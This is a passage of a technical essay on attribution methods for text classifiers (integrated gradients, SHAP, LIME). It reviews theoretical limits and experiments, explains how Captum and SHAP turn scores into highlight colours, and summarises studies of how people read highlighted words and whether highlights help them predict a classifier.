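The experiments are better evidence about trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in bacteria and abalone age) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They trained ten networks on each dataset and scored 20 test examples with five methods.

To find the correct answers, they varied one feature or pixel at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction. They then tested whether the scores predicted the direction of the effect (whether raising the feature gave a higher average output than lowering it) and its size (whether the output varied unusually strongly). Xie and Al-Moubayed also recommend evaluating direction and size separately.

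In almost all of Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing. On some tabular tasks, LIME, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients at nearby points, did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing. For integrated gradients, a baseline with every feature at its minimum generally worked better than one with every feature at zero, though both were often close to chance. They report these results only as plots.

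The tests examine the effects of small changes, so they favour local methods over integrated gradients, which measures the difference from a distant baseline. They show that people shouldn't use integrated gradients scores to answer questions about small changes. They provide little evidence about removing words, and none of the datasets contains text. The scores can still help find influential words, as in Nguyen's removal test on OLMoE, but they don't guarantee an effect.

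### Replies and extensions

The final journal version of the theorems appeared in 2024. The later papers discussed here extend the result or define its limits, and none claims that it is wrong.

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what an explanation adds for someone who already knows the prediction. They start with all the functions the model might be. The prediction rules out some of them, and the explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if it lowers the Rademacher complexity of the remaining functions, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels.

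By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. The proof changes a function in a tiny region around the input to give it the required slopes there, without changing its values at any of the sampled points. The gradient becomes informative if both the size of the slopes and how fast they change are limited. Alternatively, the developer can state how much the explanation can vary within a region around the input.

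The same argument seems to apply to integrated gradients with a single baseline, although Günther and colleagues think the method might behave differently because its path crosses a larger region. The path is a line, which has no volume in two or more dimensions, so one can change a function inside a thin tube around it without changing the function at the sampled points.

They prove a similar result for SHAP on decision trees of unlimited depth. It holds even when the model is a sum of one tree per feature, where SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly. A score can therefore be correct for one input but provide no information about others, as with "bad" and "awful".

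Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, study the opposite case, models that are nearly linear. They prove that complete and linear scores for such models must be close to the gradient times the distance from the baseline, provided that the scores also satisfy the dummy axiom and that models with nearly equal outputs get nearly equal scores. Integrated gradients doesn't satisfy the last condition, because a tiny but rapid ripple in the output can have very steep slopes.

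A similar limit follows directly from the formula for integrated gradients. Let $M$ be the fastest rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves. If no coordinate moves by more than 1, then

$$\big\lVert \mathrm{IG}(x) - \nabla F(x)\odot(x-x')\big\rVert \le \tfrac{M}{2}\,\lVert x - x'\rVert,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each slope by the distance its coordinate moves. For "not very bad", $M$ is $\sqrt{17}$, or about 4.12, which gives a limit of 3.57. The actual difference between the scores (+2, −0.5, −0.5) and (+4, −1, +1) is 2.55. In a linear model $M$ is 0, so scores, slopes and removal effects all agree. A large gap between integrated gradients and gradient times input is therefore a cheap warning that the scores may not predict effects.

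### Querying the classifier directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on changed inputs until the answer is clear. This also helps when developers have deliberately trained a model so that its gradients are misleading, which Taimeskhanov and Garreau note is possible.

They work out the cost for one feature. Suppose the output is either 0 throughout a range of length $\delta$ or reaches at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in it, and its slope is never steeper than $L$. If we test $n$ random points and report an effect when any output is positive, we never raise a false alarm, and the probability of detecting a real effect is at least

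$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n.$$

This is because an output of $\varepsilon$ can't fall to 0 within a distance of less than $\varepsilon/L$, so it stays positive over a stretch of at least $2\varepsilon/L$. The formula doesn't account for peaks at the edge of the range, where only half of this stretch lies within it.

With several features, the fraction $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$ is raised to the power of the number of features, so the number of runs needed grows quickly. For ten features with $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, Bilodeau and colleagues state that about 20,000 runs detect an effect more than 90% of the time, but their formula gives 88%. If the peak is in a corner of the range, the stretch is halved for every feature, and the same number of runs detects the effect only about 0.2% of the time.

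The calculation is simpler for text because words come from a list instead of a continuous range. If at least a tenth of the possible substitutes for a phrase change the predicted class, 22 random substitutes have at least a 90% chance of including one that does, since $1 - 0.9^{22} \approx 0.90$.

| Question about one phrase | Runs of the classifier |
|---|---|
| Does removing it change this output? | 2 |
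| What does each combination of its three words do here? | 8 |
| Does any of 22 random substitutes change the predicted class? | 23 |
| The same question in 50 texts | 1,150 |

Checking one phrase by removing it takes much less computation than integrated gradients, but one set of integrated-gradients scores covers every phrase. Removing each of the 325 phrases in a 25-word sentence would take 326 runs, including one on the unedited sentence, and trying every possible replacement for two words would take about 900 million. It makes sense to use the scores to choose a few phrases and then test those by running the classifier on edited sentences.

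Each answer holds only for the texts and changes tested. In the small model, for example, removing "very bad" has opposite effects depending on whether the text contains "not".

### From the classifier to the texts

Even a confirmed effect on the output doesn't show that a phrase distinguishes the two kinds of text. A classifier can rely on a coincidental pattern in its training data, and it can ignore a real difference if other words already provide the same information.

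Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that about 42.5% treated the scores as evidence about the data. They then tested both methods on simulated data in which they knew how each feature affected the outcome. The scores usually looked reasonable on average, but some were badly wrong about the direction or relative importance of a feature's effect. Reliable scores required an accurate model, but even accurate models produced some of these errors. The simulations didn't involve text or integrated gradients, but the main cause of error the researchers identified, correlation between features, is common in language.

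Equally accurate classifiers can rely on different words, especially when the words tend to occur together. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that with such correlated features, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" presumably means that the ranking orders every pair of features. Wang and colleagues suggest comparing the scores of several equally accurate models, because agreement between the models was associated with correct conclusions about the data. But this check can't reveal a fault that all the models learned from the same training texts.

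Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) are somewhat more optimistic, and say in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* that importance scores can provide insight into the data under certain conditions. For a phrase, however, we can usually test a claim about the data without a classifier. Suppose "not bad" occurs in 60 of 1,000 new positive reviews and 20 of 1,000 new negative ones. The difference is 4 percentage points with a standard error of about 0.9, so it is unlikely to be chance. It could still come from something else that differs between the two groups, such as website or genre, so we should repeat the comparison within each website and genre.

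Counts also depend on the labels. Phone placeholders were more common in Rodriguez Perez's "risky" advertisements, but the labelling program had used phone numbers to assign the labels, so the difference was not evidence about trafficking.

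## How people read highlighted words

Software usually turns an attribution score into a colour before a reader interprets it. Every library has its own rules for this, and the rules can make a word look more or less important without changing its score.

### From scores to colours

Captum colours positive scores green and negative scores red. It first clips each score $a$ to the range from −1 to +1, then sets the lightness of the word's background, where 100% is white:

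$$L(a) = \begin{cases} 100 - \lfloor 50a \rfloor & \text{if } a > 0 \\ 100 - \lfloor 40|a| \rfloor & \text{if } a \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The brackets mean rounding down. If a developer passes in the raw scores for "not very bad", clipping turns the +2 for "not" into +1 but leaves the −0.5 for "bad" unchanged. The colours then show "not" as twice as strong as "bad" instead of four times as strong.

Captum's tutorial avoids the clipping by dividing each text's scores by their L2 norm. Another option is to divide the scores of all texts by the largest score in any of them. Suppose a classifier gives "not very bad" its usual scores and gives "not very long" scores 25 times smaller. The last two columns show the lightness of each word.

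| Text | Raw scores | Scaled within each text | Scaled across both texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not very bad" | +2, −0.5, −0.5 | 53%, 91%, 91% | 50%, 90%, 90% |
| "not very long" | +0.08, −0.02, −0.02 | 53%, 91%, 91% | 98%, 100%, 100% |

When the highlight colors are scaled within each text, the classifier seems to rely heavily on "not" in both texts. When both texts share a scale, the second is almost white, which fits its total change of only 0.04 in the logit.

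SHAP's *text plot* scales the colours of a single text by its largest score, but uses a common colour range for texts that a user plots together. The same review can therefore look different depending on which other texts are plotted with it. Inseq, a library for models that generate text, also uses a common range by default. It lets users set the limits and prints the score in each coloured cell.

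With a shared range, if a third text contained a word with a score of +40, "not" in "not very bad" would fade to almost white. Limiting the range to ±2 would keep "not" visible, but +40 would then look the same as +2.

Small scores can disappear because Captum leaves tokens with scores between −0.025 and 0.02 white. In a review of 400 tokens with equal positive scores, dividing by the norm gives each token a score of 0.05 and a lightness of 98%. The review would look almost unhighlighted even if these tokens together accounted for a very confident prediction.

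The colours for positive and negative scores can also confuse readers. In SHAP's plots, red marks text that raises the output, while in Captum's it marks text that lowers it. Captum also shows a score of −1 in red at 60% lightness and +1 in green at 50%. Green tends to look brighter than red at the same lightness, so it's hard to know which a reader would take as stronger. Showing only positive scores avoids the comparison, but leaves "not" as the only coloured word in "not very bad".

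### Word length and other distractions

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people perceive the importance that a colour is meant to convey. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences with words highlighted in shades of red, and told them that a model was judging the sentiment. The workers rated one word in each sentence from 1 to 7 for how important they thought it was to the model.

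The highlights were random and differed between workers, so long words were no more likely than short ones to have a deep colour. Any link between word length and the ratings therefore had to come from the readers.

Schuff and colleagues analysed the ratings with an ordinal generalised additive mixed model. In simplified form, it gives each rating an underlying value

$$u = f_1(\text{colour}) + f_2(\text{word length}) + \dots + b_p,$$

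where the data determine the shape of each curve $f$, and $b_p$ accounts for participant $p$'s habit of giving high or low ratings. The full model also includes interactions between features and lets participants differ in how strongly they respond to colour. Six thresholds divide $u$ into the seven ratings. In this experiment they were −1, 1.31, 3.29, 5.15, 7.1 and 9.22, so a feature has to add about 2 to $u$ to raise a rating by one point.

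A second experiment used German sentences, a supposed fact-checking model and 25 participants. A third used English reviews again, with 60 new participants and real integrated-gradients scores. Colour had a significant effect in all three experiments. The table shows which other features had significant effects.

| Feature | English, random | German, random | English, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
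| Word length | yes | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no |
| Number of sentences already rated | yes | yes | no |
| Rank of the word's colour in its sentence | yes | no | yes |
| Sentiment of the word | yes | not tested | no |
| Word frequency | no | no | yes |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no |
| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no |
| Grammatical role | no | yes | no |

Colour had by far the largest effect in the first experiment, so participants responded mostly to the scores. The effect of word length appears only in plots. In English, ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters and then fell, while in German they levelled off after about 15.

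A capital initial added 0.41 to $u$, and full capitals added 1.91. The German thresholds are about 1.7 apart on average, so these increases are roughly a quarter of a point and about one point, respectively. The estimate for full capitals is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.96.

Word length may have an effect because longer words have larger coloured backgrounds, or because readers expect longer words to carry more meaning. In the third experiment, each participant saw 50 sentences with ordinary highlights, 50 with bar charts and 50 with adjusted colours. The effect of word length disappeared with the bar charts, which separate the scores from the text and give every word the same space. This favours the first explanation, since an expectation about long words should also affect how people read the bars. Most of the other effects remained with the bar charts, including that of a word's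 rank within its sentence.

Schuff and colleagues adjusted the colours by using their statistical model to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then making the overrated words paler and the underrated words deeper. This removed the drift in ratings over the course of the experiment but replaced the original effect of word length with a different one. The adjusted colours also no longer represent the scores themselves.

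The effect of sentiment is probably the most worrying for anyone who uses highlights to find faults. In the first experiment, participants gave higher ratings to words with strong sentiment, even though the colours were random. Some comments suggest a reason. One participant rated a red full stop only 3, unsure why it would matter to the model. A reader who thinks this way may discount a highlight that shows that a classifier relies on punctuation.

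### The influence of neighbouring words

Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, repeated the rating task with 150 Wikipedia sentences and a supposed fact-checking model. They analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random highlights and 36 who saw SHAP values from a real model. Word length again affected ratings in both groups, while sentence length had no clear effect in either. They also report an effect of capital letters in both groups, but their table gives a p-value of 0.71 for the SHAP group.

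They mainly asked whether the colour of one word changes how important its neighbour seems. They counted two neighbouring words, such as "ice hockey" or "New Zealand", as a phrase if the words formed a unit in the sentence's parse tree and were among the top 12.5% of pairs on a measure of how strongly words occur together. They then added four functions to the statistical model, one for each combination of the neighbour's side (left or right) and its relationship to the rated word (phrase or unrelated). Each function depends on the rated word's score and the difference between that score and the neighbour's.

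| Neighbour | Random highlights | SHAP highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Left, same phrase | rating moves towards the neighbour's (p = 0.038) | no clear effect (p = 0.49) |
| Right, same phrase | no clear effect (p = 0.58) | towards it for pale words, away from it for medium ones (p = 0.01) |
| Left, unrelated | rating moves away from the neighbour's (p = 0.002) | no clear effect (p = 0.37) |
| Right, unrelated | rating moves away from the neighbour's (p = 0.049) | no clear effect (p = 0.06) |

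If "New" has a deep colour, readers may see "York" as more important than its own colour indicates. "York" may look less important next to an unrelated word with a deep colour. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that people process a familiar phrase as a whole but compare unrelated words with each other.

The evidence for these effects is much weaker than for word length. With eight tests, a strict correction for multiple comparisons would probably leave only the result with p = 0.002 significant. In the random experiment, the test statistic was 581 for colour, 16 for word length and at most 1.5 for a neighbour. These statistics measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effects. The paper shows effect sizes in rating points only indirectly, in plots. Jacovi and colleagues found similar patterns with other definitions of a phrase, but those checks reuse the same ratings.

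They also suggest that reading direction plays a role, because left and right neighbours had different effects. But within phrases, the left neighbour had the influence when highlights were random, and the right neighbour did when they showed SHAP values, even though both groups read English. Jacovi and colleagues suspect this is because the SHAP values of neighbouring words depend on each other. Repeating the random experiment in Arabic or Hebrew would be a better test of reading direction.

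### Phrases that readers put together themselves

In the small model, integrated gradients assigns +2 to "not" and 0 to "bad" in the text "not bad". A reader who sees a green "not" next to a white "bad" may well conclude that the classifier handled the phrase correctly, which is true for this model.

A second classifier could ignore "bad" and add 2 to the logit whenever "not" appears. It would also score "not" at +2 and "bad" at 0, so its highlights would look identical. Removing "bad" lowers the first classifier's logit from 2 to 0 but leaves the second's unchanged. Readers' knowledge of English and the influence of neighbouring colours both encourage them to interpret the two displays the same way, and they can't tell from the highlights that the classifiers differ.

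Readers can also make the opposite error. In "not very bad", the two pale red words at the end look like a negative phrase, but removing "very bad" lowers the logit.

A display can reduce this problem by giving the phrase its own colour and number. SHAP's text plot sometimes does this by merging small groups of tokens that interact strongly and showing the group's total when a user clicks on it. But not every merged passage is a meaningful phrase. In one example from SHAP's documentation, an 82-token passage forms a single block with a score of +1.306 because the method did not split it further, so a reader can't tell which of its words mattered.

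For a review of the film *Life Stinks*, the attribution plot shows "Life" (−1.711) and "Stinks" (−2.169) as separate blocks. A reader will probably join them and conclude that the classifier wrongly treated the title as criticism. That guess is reasonable, and replacing the title with a neutral one would test it.

### Whether highlights help people predict a classifier

Highlights could help readers work with a classifier even if they misjudge some words. Researchers often test this by measuring simulatability, which is how well someone can predict a model's output. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) describes a protocol in which people predict outputs first without explanations and then with them. The gain in accuracy measures how much the explanations help.

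This test is too easy if the highlights reveal the answer. With signed scores that satisfy completeness, a reader can often predict the class by checking whether green outweighs red. Unsigned marks can reveal the class too. If a review contains both "great" and "dull" and only "dull" is marked, the prediction is probably negative. A harder test is to show people highlights for some texts, then ask them to predict the outputs for new texts without highlights.

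People's knowledge of the task also makes the results hard to interpret. Suppose a two-class sentiment classifier is right 90% of the time, a person is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If the person just gave their own judgment of the sentiment, they would match the classifier's output on 86% of the texts. They would match it on only 5% of the texts the classifier gets wrong, which are the ones where an explanation could help most.

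*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) tested how well people could predict a model's output using explanations based on groups of related features instead of single words. Participants first classified 20 beer reviews and 20 news texts themselves, then predicted the model's output using an explanation. The models were right on 80% to 90% of the selected texts, so each set contained only two to four model errors. Any improvement in the second step could come partly from reading the same text again.

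Many recent studies use another model in place of people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses the gain in a model's prediction accuracy to estimate how useful explanations are to people, citing earlier evidence that the two are correlated. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a judge model was better at predicting how a language model would answer altered questions after reading a description of the highest-scoring parts of the input. Among the explanations based on attribution, whole sentences helped most. Rewriting the top-scoring evidence in more fluent language added very little, which suggests that the choice of evidence mattered more than its presentation.

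*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found less benefit when language models had to predict a classifier's outputs. When the prompt named the classes, prompts with concept-based explanations did little better than matching prompts without them. The study also examined word scores and written explanations to see whether the language models were simply solving the classification task themselves. People can take the same shortcut, but they may not use highlights the way a language model uses a written list of words. The gains with the judge model are therefore weak evidence that coloured words would help a person, especially since colour and word length played no part in that test.
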